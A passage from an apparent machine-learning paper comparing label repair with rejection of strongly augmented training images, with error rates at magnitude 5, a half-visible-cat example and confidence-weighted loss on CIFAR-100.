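None of these studies compares repair with rejection on the same transformed images, though the experiment with increasing magnitudes comes closest. At magnitude 5, the error with the teacher was 27.0%. Rejecting every strong copy would have meant training only on unaltered images, which gives an error of about 18%. When most copies are ruined, discarding them is clearly better than softening their labels.

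Repair works better than rejection when the damage is mild, because rejection also discards useful variation. If a crop leaves half a cat visible, a target of 0.8 for "cat" describes the image reasonably well, whereas DCAug must either accept the full label or fall back on the weak version. Pasting back a region also keeps the altered background, provided the method finds the right region. Weighting the loss by confidence lies between repair and rejection, because a low weight nearly removes an image from training. On CIFAR-100, for example, a blank frame has a weight of only 0.01.
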